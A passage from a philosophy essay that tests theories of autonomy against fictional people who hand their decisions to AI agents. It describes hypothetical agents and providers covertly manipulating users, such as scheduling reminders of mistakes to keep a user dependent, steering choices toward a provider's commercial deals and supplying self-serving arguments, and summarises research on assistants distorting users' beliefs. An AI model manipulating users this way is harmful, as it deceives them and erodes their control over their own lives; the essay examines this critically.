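To apply the 2009 version, we first need an accurate history of the person's wish to delegate. We then imagine them reflecting on the wish in light of that history, more than once, in different moods and different company, with nothing interfering. They fail the test if they would feel and judge that the wish has no place in their life.

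Ana passes easily, since she knows her history and is comfortable with it. Farid has the same history and also passes. The banks, clinics and employers changed what he can do, but they didn't produce his wish to delegate. Christman does say that autonomous people must be able to alter the characteristics they are alienated from, but this requirement doesn't extend to their circumstances. Farid could stop wanting to delegate, though he would then be stuck with an arrangement he disliked.

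Carla's case resembles one in Christman's chapter, in which a woman devoted to revolutionary activities discovers that she is devoted only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. Her autonomy is in question if she would disavow her commitment on learning this. Suppose a former employee of the provider showed Carla the plan for her account, which scheduled reminders of small mistakes for evenings when she was tired. If she would be disgusted and want to be rid of her wish to delegate, she already fails the test, even though she is content and hasn't seen the plan.

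Another Carla might read the same plan and be furious with the provider, but keep the agent because she hates paperwork. She passes the 2009 version of the test but probably fails the 1991 version, because she would have resisted the reminders if she had noticed their purpose. The 2009 result seems better, because she now knows the facts and it would be strange to insist that her wish is still the company's and not her own.

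A third Carla might not mind the campaign. She passes both versions, unless the campaign also produced her indifference. Christman raises this possibility in a note to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He criticises a similar view of Robert Young's because fierce conditioning could leave people identifying with a desire even after they learned its source. To guard against this, Christman requires that nothing distort the person's reflection. So even if Carla is untroubled when she reads the plan, we still need some reason to think that she could have been troubled, such as her having the same reaction after a month away from the agent.

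Ben passes Christman's test unless reflecting on how he came to rely on the agent would trouble him. Gerald Dworkin's later view required only that Ben be able to question this reliance. In his chapter, Christman rejects that requirement as too weak, because people who never use this ability are not autonomous in acting on traits they would find unacceptable if they did. If Ben reflected, he would learn that two updates had switched on the replies and the payments, and that he had left them on. Most people would probably not mind this, and if Ben wouldn't either, he passes.

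Finding out whether someone would accept how a preference arose is harder, because reflecting on a preference can change it. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Similarly, Ben might become uneasy about the agent only because somebody had asked him to justify it.

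It is also odd to credit Ben with governing his life because of thoughts he has never had. Christman allows this largely for a political reason. Most people know themselves rather poorly, and he thinks institutions should still treat them as the representatives of their own values. That is a good reason not to interfere with Ben, but a weaker reason to say he directs his own affairs.

Whether Daniel passes Christman's test depends on whether he can still reflect as Christman requires. In the first year he can, because he remembers what he cared about before, and Christman asks only for piecemeal reflection, in which people examine one part of their character while relying on the rest. After ten years, the agent will have chosen much of what he relies on. If Daniel then asks whether seeing less of his old friend fits the story of his life, he will be comparing one of the agent's choices with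 many others. This doesn't prove that he fails, since everybody's standards come from somewhere. But his lack of alienation becomes weaker evidence of autonomy each year, because he has fewer independent commitments that could give him grounds to object.

### Wanting one's choices formed by any process whatever

Christman's strongest argument for counting delegators as autonomous is in another footnote to the 1991 paper. He is responding to theorists who think that some ways of forming choices destroy autonomy whatever the person thinks of them. He replies that, for any such process, he can imagine someone in a fantastic enough situation who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. For her, the process expresses self-government, and she simply "chooses unconventional means for getting what she wants". Christman adds that a full defence would have to criticise the rival accounts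 at length, which he does not attempt.

Ana's situation is realistic. She wanted an agent to make most of her decisions, for ordinary reasons and after weeks of thought. Anyone who says the agent's choices cannot express her self-government has to explain why her own decision to delegate them does not count.

The argument works only if the wish for the process is itself autonomous, so it doesn't help Carla, whose wish is in doubt. It doesn't help Ben either, because he never formed a wish about how his choices should come about. It helps Esther only if we have already established that her deference is her own.

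If someone could autonomously want any given process, it follows from the footnote's argument only that no process destroys autonomy in every possible case. A process may still destroy autonomy in most actual cases, where people did not ask for it. Someone who did ask for it may also lose autonomy as it continues. Daniel might autonomously choose an arrangement that slowly removes his ability to reconsider it, so that by the tenth year he could no longer renew or withdraw his choice.

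Christman's talk of means also fits Ana better than Daniel. Ana wants to have no debt and eat less salt, and the agent is her means to those ends. Daniel has let the agent decide what he wants. He can still describe it as a means to an untroubled life, and if that is what he cares about most, the footnote covers him. It covers him less well if he has no aim of his own for the agent's choices to serve.

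### Histories that leave no resistance

In *Autonomy and Oppressive Socialization* (1991), Paul Benson raised a problem about people whose upbringing has shaped their standards of judgement. He describes a college student who does well and has many friends but still feels inadequate because she lacks the right look, which she spends a great deal of time and money trying to achieve. If her socialisation has been thorough, she won't resist it on reflection, because it has also taught her what to regard as a good reason.

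Esther may be in the same position. Suppose she learns that her low opinion of her judgement came from a family that laughed whenever she offered a view. She might reject that opinion, in which case she fails Christman's test and the case is easy. But she might equally say that her family laughed because she was usually wrong. She would then see the history as confirming her wish to delegate, and she would pass the test because the damage was so complete.

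Christman can reply that Esther's reflection is distorted. His list of distorting factors includes drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that stops people considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits their chances to raise questions. Esther's childhood could belong on the list if her family punished every independent opinion. Ordinary mockery is a less clear case, because Christman describes these factors as guaranteeing a particular result. If he also counted any upbringing that makes a conclusion likely, hardly anyone's reflection would count as undistorted.

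Mele's own historical conditions, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), offer another way to assess Esther's case. Roughly, he counts people as compelled to have an attitude if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for controlling their mental lives and they are now practically unable to shed it. He also requires that they didn't arrange the bypassing themselves and that they have no independent attitudes that would support identifying with the result. Esther could meet these conditions without feeling any resistance. We would need to know whether she could come to trust herself, perhaps after a year of making decisions that turned out well.

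Carla probably isn't compelled in Mele's sense. She thought carefully about delegating, so the provider did not bypass her capacities altogether, and she could probably give up the wish if she learned the truth. If she would give it up, Christman's verdict is harsher than Mele's. It also seems the better verdict in her case, because a wish she keeps only because she doesn't know the truth is a poor guide to how she wants to live, even if she could easily give it up.

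### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Farid raises a different historical worry, that he may be content because he has no alternative. Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has changed unconsciously to suit the available options, as when the fox stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that such preferences undermine autonomy, but thinks Elster fails to explain why. Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after we exclude desires formed by certain faulty mechanisms, which doesn't explain what makes a mechanism faulty.

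Elster also wants to exempt what he calls character planning, in which people recognise that their options are limited and deliberately shape their wishes to fit. Colburn points out that asking whether a preference was formed consciously is not enough to separate character planning from adaptive preferences, since people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and those desires are not suspect. He attributes the problem with adaptive preferences to covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he recognised that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them.

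Farid's original wish was not adaptive, since he chose to delegate while the banks would still deal with him, but it could become adaptive. Suppose he gives up the choir, has his evenings free, and now says that talking to banks was always beneath him. If he thinks this only because the banks have stopped talking to people, and could not keep thinking it if he saw that this was why, the influence is covert. If he says instead that he can't change the arrangement and has decided to make the best of it, he is planning his character, and Colburn does not object.

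Colburn and Christman may disagree about Farid if he has adapted without knowing it but would accept the fact calmly if he learned of it. On Christman's account, Farid is already autonomous because he would accept it. Colburn seems committed to saying that the preference is not fully Farid's until he sees what explains it and decides for himself.

### Presuming autonomy until there is a reason to doubt it

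Quante thinks Christman's condition is unclear about the many people between wholehearted endorsement and deep alienation. A delegator might regret relying on her agent, complain about it to friends and carry on. If any alienation defeats autonomy, she lacks autonomy, and so do many ordinary people who dislike their own habits. If only deep alienation defeats it, the standard is very low, because Christman describes deeply alienated people as unable to present even a minimally settled sense of themselves.

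Quante also objects that people exercise autonomy when they criticise their own traits, so a negative verdict does not show that they have lost it unless the conflict damages their capacity to act. He then asks whose standards govern the imagined reflection. Esther's upbringing may have corrupted her own standards, but using an observer's would disconnect the account from her life.

Christman proposes that we presume people autonomous and examine the presumption only when someone has sufficient reason to challenge it. Neither Ana's unusual way of life nor Ben's failure to reflect would be such a reason, but the provider's campaign would be one in Carla's case. This approach fits how people treat one another, and it protects delegators from having to prove their autonomy to anyone who finds their lives strange.

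The presumption is a problem when the evidence is hidden. If only the provider knows what it did, nobody will challenge Carla's autonomy, so the better the provider hides its campaign, the more likely we are to keep presuming that she is autonomous. Quante's proposal also leaves open what makes a challenge succeed. Even after somebody produces the provider's plan, we still have to ask something like Christman's question about how Carla would respond to it.

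### Reflecting with the help of the agent

Contented delegators are likely to reflect on their delegation as they do most things, with the agent's help. Ben might ask it to list the advantages and disadvantages of continuing to delegate. Carla might ask it whether anyone had influenced her. Christman requires an adequate description of how the preference arose, but in Carla's case the company that supplies the description has something to hide.

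Even an honest agent could distort reflection by selecting what the person sees. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products people are shown, already do this. Users usually can't see what a system has left out or change how it selects, and their preferences may adapt to what remains. Such a system is plausibly a distorting factor in Christman's sense for someone who gets nearly all their information through it. As a general rule, this is too strong, because newspapers and friends also filter what people hear, and a recommender seldom guarantees a conclusion. Ben's agent would be a more serious problem if it described life without its help only as a list of overdue bills, and he consulted nothing else.

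*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how people respond when an assistant takes over their judgement. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. More than 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. The researchers counted deference as disempowering only if it led to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions out of line with the person's own values, which is close to Christman's concern with authenticity.

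Severe potential was rare, and Anthropic estimates it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. Users mostly asked for this help. They wanted to know what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and they usually accepted the answer.

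The researchers found signs that the distortion had actually happened in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is very close to what Christman means by alienation, though it concerns a single act rather than a standing commitment.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or made value judgements against their own values. It was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users went on believing them.

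The study compared different conversations and did not follow anyone over time, so it does not prove that people enjoy deferring and regret it later. It could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The signs of distorted action often included expressions of regret, so low ratings for those conversations are not surprising. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. And these were chats, mostly about particular problems, whereas Ana has a standing arrangement with an agent that acts for her.

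The favourable ratings do show that approval at the time is weak evidence of what someone would think on sustained reflection. The users with false beliefs pose the most serious problem for Christman's test, because they could reflect sincerely on what had happened and still be pleased with it. If Carla's agent has convinced her that she used to miss one bill in three, when she actually missed one in fifty, her reflection will rest on a false belief before she even considers her values.

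Delegators also can't assume that an assistant's training will make it send them back to their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't reduce the share of disempowering answers, though it didn't raise it much either. The researchers admit that their grading was noisy and sometimes scored identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". Such a phrase would not help Esther much, because she doesn't believe it.

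An agent can still help with reflection. Its log of the past year is probably more accurate than Ben's memory, and he could use it to see which decisions he had stopped making. To check the agent's contribution, he needs records he can read without its summary, a conversation with someone who has no stake in the answer, and perhaps a few weeks of handling his own letters. Daniel needs these checks most, because if he asks his agent whether he should go on letting it choose his goals, it may answer by pointing out how well the arrangement serves the goals it chose.

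## Westlund's test: whether the person can give reasons of their own

Frankfurt and Christman both judge a preference by the person's attitude to it, so someone who gladly lives for another person can pass both their tests. Thomas Hill described such a person in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). His Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She moves to another city so that he can have a better job, and thinks her own friendships hardly matter by comparison. He doesn't defer to her about other things in return. She is happy and takes pride in living this way, but she doesn't serve him in order to be happy. She seldom forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his.

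Many readers feel that she isn't running her own life but struggle to say why. Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-Written Lives*, argues that no account based on a person's true self can explain it. People are so malleable that deference can become one of their deepest values, and they may acquire it through the same upbringing that gave them the rest. If her whole self is deferential, then on such an account she governs herself even when she defers. Garnett stipulates that nobody threatens her and that she has acceptable alternatives, which he admits is probably untrue of most women in unequal relationships. Without that stipulation, the pressure on her would be enough to explain what is wrong, and we would learn nothing from her values.

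Andrea Westlund looks for the trouble in how the wife responds when somebody questions her.

### What counts as answering

Westlund set out her condition in 2003 and developed it in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009). It holds that autonomous people are disposed to hold themselves "answerable to external critical perspectives" on the commitments that guide what they do. Suppose the Deferential Wife's sister asks her why she always puts her husband first. Herr explains in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* that, on Westlund's view, a deeply deferential wife will keep referring the sister to her husband's perspective, because she has no basis for deferring that isn't itself deferential. Westlund adds in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011) that such a person hears the challenge as addressed through her to someone else.

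Christman suggested that the wife lacks the ability to sift through her reasons for holding her values. Westlund disagrees. The wife may be quite capable of examining objections and constructing arguments, but she doesn't expect herself to do so. An answerable person feels that she owes a suitable response to people entitled to ask for one.

The condition is undemanding in other respects. The person doesn't have to persuade the critic or be persuaded, she need not have examined her commitment thoroughly beforehand, and the critic can be imaginary. According to Herr, Westlund doesn't even require people to be willing or able to give reasons on demand, and lets them ignore challenges that are out of place. The critic must have a relationship to the person that makes the question appropriate, as a relative, neighbour or fellow citizen might, and the challenge must suit the occasion. Ana can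 ignore a stranger on a train who asks why software chooses her meals, but her sister has a better claim to an answer. Ana also needs some humility, by which Westlund means being open to finding that she can't defend herself.

Westlund applies this test to Oshana's example of a woman in Afghanistan under the Taliban who accepts a subordinate life. Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous, whatever the woman thinks of her position. Westlund imagines two such women, equally committed to their subordination. One is prepared to take up her critics' objections, although they don't convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. Herr doubts that more than a few real women resembled either of them, since conditions under the Taliban were so coercive, and she thinks the example encourages a stereotype of religious women. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions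 about real Afghans from the example, but it still shows what Westlund requires, because the two women differ only in how they respond to criticism.

*Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (Benson, 2011) describes answerability as one necessary condition of autonomy. Whether it is also sufficient matters a good deal for Farid.

### Interviewing Ana and Daniel

Westlund's condition could be tested with a simple interview. Someone with a reason to care asks the delegator why they delegate, raises an objection, and checks whether the delegator answers with reasons of their own.

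Over dinner, Ana's sister asks her why she lets a computer run her life. Ana says that she would rather be at choir than on the phone to the insurer. Her sister objects that the agent arranged this dinner too, and that it would have been nice if Ana had thought of it herself. "I did think of it," Ana says. "I told it to invite you once a month." Then she thinks about it and admits that an automatic invitation probably doesn't feel much like being asked. She decides to ring her sister herself in future, but to keep the agent for everything else.

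Ana's reasons come from things she cares about, and her sister's objection affected her thinking. She would also have passed the test if she had taken the objection seriously and then told her sister not to be sentimental.

Daniel's old friend asks why they hardly see each other now. Daniel says the agent compared two years of his calendar with his sleep and found that their evenings were taking energy he needs for Spanish. "But do you think Spanish matters more?" the friend asks. Daniel says the summary explains it better than he could. His friend asks why he lets software settle that kind of question at all. "It says people who let it choose do better in the long run," Daniel says, and offers to forward the analysis.

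Daniel's last answer counts most against him. He needs a reason of his own for deferring to the agent, but not for each goal, just as Ana doesn't need one for each tin of soup. He could have said that he chose badly for twenty years and has been calmer since he stopped choosing. If he had also been prepared to reconsider when his friend pointed out that he seemed lonely, he would have passed. Daniel thought carefully before handing over his affairs, as Ana did, so he may once have had a reason like that. In this conversation he no longer has one, and he defends his reliance on the agent by relying on the agent. Stoljar's comments, from the same symposium as Benson's, quote the reaction that Westlund thinks such people provoke: "That's so-and-so speaking, not you!"

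So Daniel fails Westlund's test if he can't give reasons of his own for his aims, not just because the agent picks them. His arrangement makes failure more likely than Ana's does, because the agent that supplies his aims also supplies the arguments for them.

Being questioned might do Daniel some good. He may go home and notice that he misses those evenings. *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife*, a dissertation from the University of California, Riverside, recommends drawing deeply deferential people into this kind of conversation to increase their autonomy without disrespecting it.

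### Ben, Carla and Farid

If Ben's sister asked him why he lets software answer his letters, he would probably say that he had never thought about it. He could still pass Westlund's test. She believes that most people hold some deep values that nobody has ever challenged, and she doesn't think this means they lack autonomy. Her test is how they would respond if someone did challenge them. Ben passes if he treats his sister's question as his to answer, even if he has to work out the answer as he speaks, but not if he says "that's how it came" and sees nothing further to explain.

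Asking Ben outright is a good way to apply Westlund's test, because the test is whether he is ready to respond when asked. The same method worked poorly for Frankfurt's test, since the question might create the endorsement it was meant to detect.

Stoljar objects that a disposition that is never triggered is no better than the hypothetical reflection that Westlund finds too weak in other theories. She adds that people learn to answer for themselves through education, open debate and contact with many points of view, which oppressed people may never get. Westlund replies that most cultures are varied enough to give people some basis for criticism. Even without one, she sees an important difference between people who are open to rethinking their values and people who are not. The objection has some force in Ben's case, though for the more trivial reason that if his sister puts her question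 in a letter, the AI agent will answer it instead of him.

Carla can readily give her own reasons. She hates paperwork and worries about missing bills, and if someone objects that she rarely missed any, she will think about it. Westlund says that an obscure outside influence on someone's values is "domesticated" when the person holds herself answerable for the commitments it helped to shape, because she can then review both the commitments and the influence. Westlund was discussing oppressive social processes, but the same reasoning would cover the provider's campaign. Carla passes if she would treat the leaked plan as an objection she had to answer. The version of Carla who would be disgusted by the plan therefore passes Westlund's test today, although she already fails Christman's.

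Christman's verdict seems preferable here, because it is generous to call an influence domesticated while the company responsible for it is still hiding it.

Farid passes easily, because nothing the banks have done affects how he answers for his wish to delegate. But Westlund's *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* argues that people can share authority over their choices with others by using normative powers, such as the power to give permission or make a promise. These powers depend partly on other people's recognition. Ana used one to authorise her agent, and can use it again to withdraw that authority. If Farid told his bank that the agent no longer spoke for him, and the bank went on taking instructions only from the agent, his words would not have their proper effect. Westlund thinks such failures compromise autonomy, so on this later view Farid may have lost some autonomy even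 though he can explain himself well.

### Esther and the standing to answer

When her sister asks why she delegates, Esther says that she would only get things wrong. Her sister points out that Esther kept the family's accounts for ten years without a serious mistake. Esther might reply that this is true, but that she was sick with worry every month and chose the wrong mortgage. She would then be engaging with the objection, so she would pass Westlund's test despite her low opinion of her own judgement. Or she might reply that she isn't the person to ask and her sister should take it up with the agent. In that case her deference would be deep in Westlund's sense.

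Paul Benson would want to know more about how Esther sees herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from his *Free Agency and Self-Worth* (1994). An excitable, imaginative woman is prone to emotional outbursts in public, and her husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him, and the medical establishment backs his reasons, so she comes to share his view. She becomes disoriented and loses her sense of self-worth. Her ability to reason is intact, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. In a 2005 paper, he says autonomy requires people to treat themselves as fit and worthy to speak for their own conduct.

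This is a weak substantive account. Benson stresses that autonomous people needn't believe in equality or hold a liberal view of their own worth. Esther could be autonomous even if she thought her brother was wiser than her about everything. She only has to think that she can answer for her own decisions and that it is her place to do so.

Westlund agrees that a severe lack of confidence could destroy someone's autonomy, and thinks that too much could as well, by making a person unresponsive to criticism. But she is reluctant to make any particular belief about oneself a requirement for autonomy. The Deferential Wife lacks self-worth in the sense that she counts her interests as secondary, but she has plenty in another sense, since she believes she has a proper role and takes pride in performing it. Westlund would rather say that holding oneself answerable is itself a form of self-respect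 and doesn't need a separate attitude behind it.

Westlund and Benson would probably disagree about Esther if she insisted that her opinion was worthless and then argued her case for half an hour. Westlund can count her as autonomous, but Benson would have to decide whether she believes what she says about herself. Westlund's approach seems more sensible, because people often say they are no judge of something and then judge it at length. Thinking oneself hopeless with money is also different from thinking one's reasons not worth hearing, and the first can be a good reason to get help. Esther's view that her judgement counts for little could mean either. If it has spread from the first to the second, she fails both Westlund's test and Benson's.

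### Whether Ana and Daniel defer to their agents

Garnett doesn't think that the Deferential Wife's lack of autonomy consists in a failure to justify herself. Some deferential people understand their deference and can explain it without confusion. He thinks they lack autonomy because someone else rules them, and he defines the attitude that puts them in this position as follows:

*Person B has a disposition of practical deference to A if B is disposed to treat A's wanting something as an especially weighty reason, in itself, for bringing it about, whatever that something is.*

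Robbery victims are in a similar position. If a robber demands a wallet at gunpoint, his wanting it gives the victim a strong reason to hand it over. If he had instead demanded a ring or told the victim to stand on one leg, the victim would have had an equally strong reason to obey. The Deferential Wife treats her husband's wishes in the same way, even though he doesn't threaten her.

Garnett has to show that his definition doesn't also cover everyone who takes advice or loves somebody. He imagines a patient who reads on his doctor's screen that she has a grudge against him and has recommended medicine X to harm him, though she judges that medicine Y would be best. A patient who still wants to rely on her expertise will take Y, because he was following her judgement and not her wishes. Love is different from deference too. A parent lets a toddler wear her red shoes because it is good for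 the child to have some control over her clothes, not simply because the child wants to wear them.

Garnett's example of someone who chooses to defer is a man who has long dreamt of being an architect. His father tells him to take over the family farm, and he obeys because he believes that sons should. He never decides that he was wrong, but he often thinks about the other life. Nobody forced him to defer, so he chose autonomously, which Garnett calls second-order autonomy. But he gave up first-order autonomy by letting his father's wishes settle his career. Garnett compares him to a novelist who decides to work from someone else's plot. She has control over the book, but she is less fully its author than if she had devised the plot herself. A deferential life may therefore be chosen autonomously, but it is necessarily less autonomous than a life without deference. Garnett adds that it could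 still be a better life all things considered.

Ana's life isn't deferential in this sense. When her agent orders low-salt soup, it is acting on her own wish. She accepts its choices because she expects them to serve her aims, and would overrule them if they stopped doing so. Garnett describes a woman who had always wanted a grand, conservative household and married a man whose wishes fitted that plan. She looks deferential because she dresses and entertains exactly as he wishes, but she would look for another husband if he suggested moving to a beach hut in Bermuda. Ana would similarly look for another agent if hers began replacing choir practice with business seminars.

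Daniel's case is harder to classify. Suppose he discovers that his agent recommended Spanish because the provider has a deal with a language school, although the agent's own assessment favoured swimming. If he takes up swimming, he was relying on the agent's judgement, like the patient who takes medicine Y. If he carries on with Spanish because the agent selected it, he is treating its selection as a reason in itself, and he resembles the Deferential Wife only in this second case.

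The first Daniel's autonomy is still in some doubt, however. Garnett says that deferring to someone's judgement can also undermine autonomy, and leaves it to others to say when. A doctor judges what will make the patient well, which doesn't depend on what the doctor wants. It is less clear what an agent judges when it decides how much an old friendship is worth to Daniel. That presumably depends on what Daniel cares about, but he has asked the agent to settle that too. The agent then has nothing of Daniel's to judge his aims against, so judging them is little different from choosing them for him.

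Software may not want anything, in which case Daniel can't strictly be deferring to its wishes. But Garnett's definition allows A to be a corporate agent, so if the software steers people towards what the provider wants, Daniel may be deferring to a company without realising it. On the broader view in *The Abnegated Self*, people can hand over their agency to external pressures or even an idea, as well as to another person, so Daniel could have given something up even if nobody received it.

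Garnett also notes that two people can't fully defer to each other. If each most wants whatever the other wants, neither can ever form a desire. Daniel and his agent come close to this, since the agent is supposed to pursue his aims and he takes his aims from the agent. Yet they have arrived at Spanish, so the goal must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the provider's interests or what the software learned about people in general.

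### The argument that people ought to defer

Some people would say that Daniel has the right idea. *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* (2025) sets out the case for deferring to AI in order to oppose it. It was published by the Cosmos Institute, which runs programmes for technologists interested in philosophy. The essay opens with the "Claude Boys", high-school students who supposedly carry an AI assistant everywhere, constantly ask it what to do, and "live by the Claude and die by the Claude". The institute says that the Claude Boys began as a humorous post on X in late 2024, and that hundreds of people online then adopted the identity and set up websites for it. No one has observed such a group of students, and no one knows how many of the people online actually let Claude run their lives.

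The serious argument starts from what forecasters call the outside view. People often predict better when they set aside their impressions of a case and look at how similar cases turned out. A defender of deference extends this from prediction to choice, and the Cosmos Institute gives four reasons that such a person might offer:

- People neglect scale. One identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of statistical deaths, and they discount the future.
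- Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small groups, and an AI could draw on more knowledge and reason more consistently.
- They fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change, which an AI could help with by steering individual choices.
- They don't even satisfy their own preferences. They eat and drink too much, and might report being happier if an AI chose for them.

Only the last of the four has much to do with Ana, whose agent keeps her from eating salt. It is also the least threatening to her autonomy, because she is falling short of her own standard. The other three would justify replacing people's aims with better ones, which is closer to what Daniel has accepted.

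The institute replies that a good life is more than a set of good results. People develop by choosing, making mistakes and learning from them, and someone who is given every answer misses that development. Some goods, such as family love and courage in war, can't be measured on one scale. People's commitments to particular friends and relatives lose their character when an outside system decides how to honour them. The institute also finds two inconsistencies in the case for deference. If we have almost no idea what the best future looks like, we can't be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give the AI. And if the AI shapes people's preferences while claiming to satisfy them, their reported satisfaction proves little.

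The last point is strong and applies directly to Carla and Daniel. The argument about development is less convincing as a general objection to delegating. Ana doesn't grow much by comparing insurers, and she may learn more from a year of singing. The institute's argument is stronger for decisions about whom to see and what to care about. Even then, it mostly shows that people who hand over such decisions miss something valuable, and they might miss it without losing autonomy.

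Someone who defers to Claude because of these four arguments can pass Westlund's test, since the belief that human judgement is biased is a reason for deferring that doesn't appeal to Claude's authority. But this belief can be turned against every criticism. He can treat a friend's objection, or his own doubt, as another product of biased human judgement that Claude should settle. If he reasons like this, he has stopped holding himself answerable, however good his original argument was.

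### Responsibility, autonomy and fluent answers

Natalie Stoljar argues in *Answerability* that Westlund has described a condition for something other than autonomy. Being answerable may be enough to make a person morally responsible, Stoljar says, but not to make her autonomous. Westlund has encouraged this reading by calling her condition "responsibility for self", as she did in her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001). In her reply to critics, Westlund says she is interested in the idea of a motive being one's own mainly because it suggests being answerable for that motive.

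Farid can answer for being content with his agent, and his friends can reasonably hold him to what he says. But the banks, the clinics and his employer decide whether he keeps using one. If autonomy includes some power over how one lives, he may be fully responsible for his attitude and still lack autonomy.

If answerability is only a necessary condition, as Benson describes it, Westlund could accept this. But she also concludes that the responsive woman under the Taliban is autonomous, and a necessary condition can't establish that by itself. She resists Stoljar out of respect for people in such positions. Severe constraints seem to undermine people's autonomy, but saying so seems to erase their agency and dismiss what they value. Stoljar calls this the "agency dilemma." A woman who has listened to the objections and answered them has good reason to resent being told that she isn't governing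 her life. Stoljar tries to resolve the dilemma by separating autonomy from having a perspective of one's own and from being responsible. We could then take Farid's answers seriously and still say that the banks have reduced his autonomy.

Another objection is that articulate people pass too easily. In the same symposium, James Rocha gives the example of Clayton Bigsby, a character in a sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who has written many books defending his views and doesn't know that he is black. Rocha thinks Bigsby could go on defending those views after he found out, and so would count as autonomous on Westlund's account, even though his own values now imply that he is inferior. Westlund replies that Bigsby fails the test because he is too confident in his arguments to be answerable for them, since he can't entertain the possibility that he is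 wrong.

This is a good reply about Bigsby, who is comically rigid. It works less well for people who have a pleasant, open manner and plenty of arguments. Garnett warns that such arguments can conceal deference, and that the person deferred to may have supplied them. Daniel's agent could easily give him three thoughtful reasons for learning Spanish and a graceful concession to make when a friend objects. He might then sound more reflective than Ana, who tends to say the first thing that comes into her head.

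Garnett's remedy is to watch what a person's choices follow over time, so the friend will learn more from two conversations a month apart than from one long one. Suppose the agent drops Spanish a month later and enrols Daniel in a pottery class. If he is immediately just as eloquent about pottery, and can't say what was wrong with his reasons for Spanish, then his reasons follow the agent's selections. If he argues with the agent, or keeps going to Spanish because he has come to like it, then at least some of his reasons for Spanish were his own.

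Watching for changes wouldn't help with someone whose reasons never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy returns to Benson's college student, who spends a lot of time and money trying to look right. She may feel entirely competent to answer for this, because she answers in terms of the fashion industry's standards and believes they apply to her. People who have embraced an oppressive norm are often confident enough to explain it to anyone. Westlund accepts that such people can be autonomous if they remain open to criticism, but she suspects that oppression damages this openness more often than we would like to think. Critics who still doubt the student's autonomy have to look at the norm she is defending.

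## Stoljar's test: whether the preference rests on a false norm

Natalie Stoljar does look at the norm. Her paper *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) begins with what she calls the feminist intuition, a judgement she thinks many feminists share. The intuition is that a preference influenced by oppressive norms of femininity isn't autonomous, however carefully the person has reflected on it. These norms concern how women should behave or what gives them worth, and Benson's student has absorbed one of them.

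Stoljar asks which kinds of upbringing are incompatible with autonomy. She isn't suspicious of social influence as such, and Ana's inherited thrift would not worry her.

### The women in Luker's study

Stoljar's main example comes from *Taking Chances* (1975), in which the sociologist Kristin Luker reported interviews with California women who had taken risks with contraception, become pregnant and decided to have an abortion. According to *Limiting Heteronomy* (Rodríguez Apólito, 2020), the study interests feminists because earlier researchers had tended to blame such risks on immaturity or low self-esteem, while Luker thought the women's decisions were logical given how they saw their situation. Her subjects were not particularly young and had at least a basic education.

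The women had weighed medical, biological, economic and social considerations. Using contraception meant planning for sex, and other people might think badly of a single woman who did that. Pregnancy also had possible benefits, since it would prove that a woman was fertile and might push a hesitant partner to commit. Some were disappointed once they were pregnant, but others said the risk had been worth it.

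Stoljar then goes through five conditions that procedural theorists have proposed. Roughly, they ask whether:

1. the woman would still accept the preference if she reflected on it
2. it fits with her other preferences and values
3. she endorses it
4. she knows her own motives
5. nothing is inhibiting her reflection.

Stoljar concludes that Luker's women meet all five. She thinks they also meet Benson's condition, because they still regard themselves as able to justify what they do, although Benson objects to crediting all of them with this. But according to the feminist intuition, they were not autonomous, so something else must be missing.

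Stoljar locates the fault in the norms behind the women's reasoning. The women counted planning for sex as a cost because of a norm against sex before marriage, and they counted pregnancy as a benefit because of a norm that childbearing makes a woman worthier. Both norms are false. The women might never have stated them, but they accepted preferences derived from them. Stoljar compares two smokers. An adult who decides that the pleasure outweighs the risk may be choosing badly. A teenager may weigh the two just as competently, but count glamour among the benefits of smoking. Stoljar expects us to doubt the teenager's autonomy more than the adult's.

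Because conditions on reflection and self-worth don't explain the difference, Stoljar concludes that autonomy needs a strong substantive condition. This condition would not rule out taking risks with contraception, since another woman might take the same risk without relying on a false norm. It would not rule out delegating one's affairs either. Two delegators with identical settings could get different verdicts if only one relied on a false norm.

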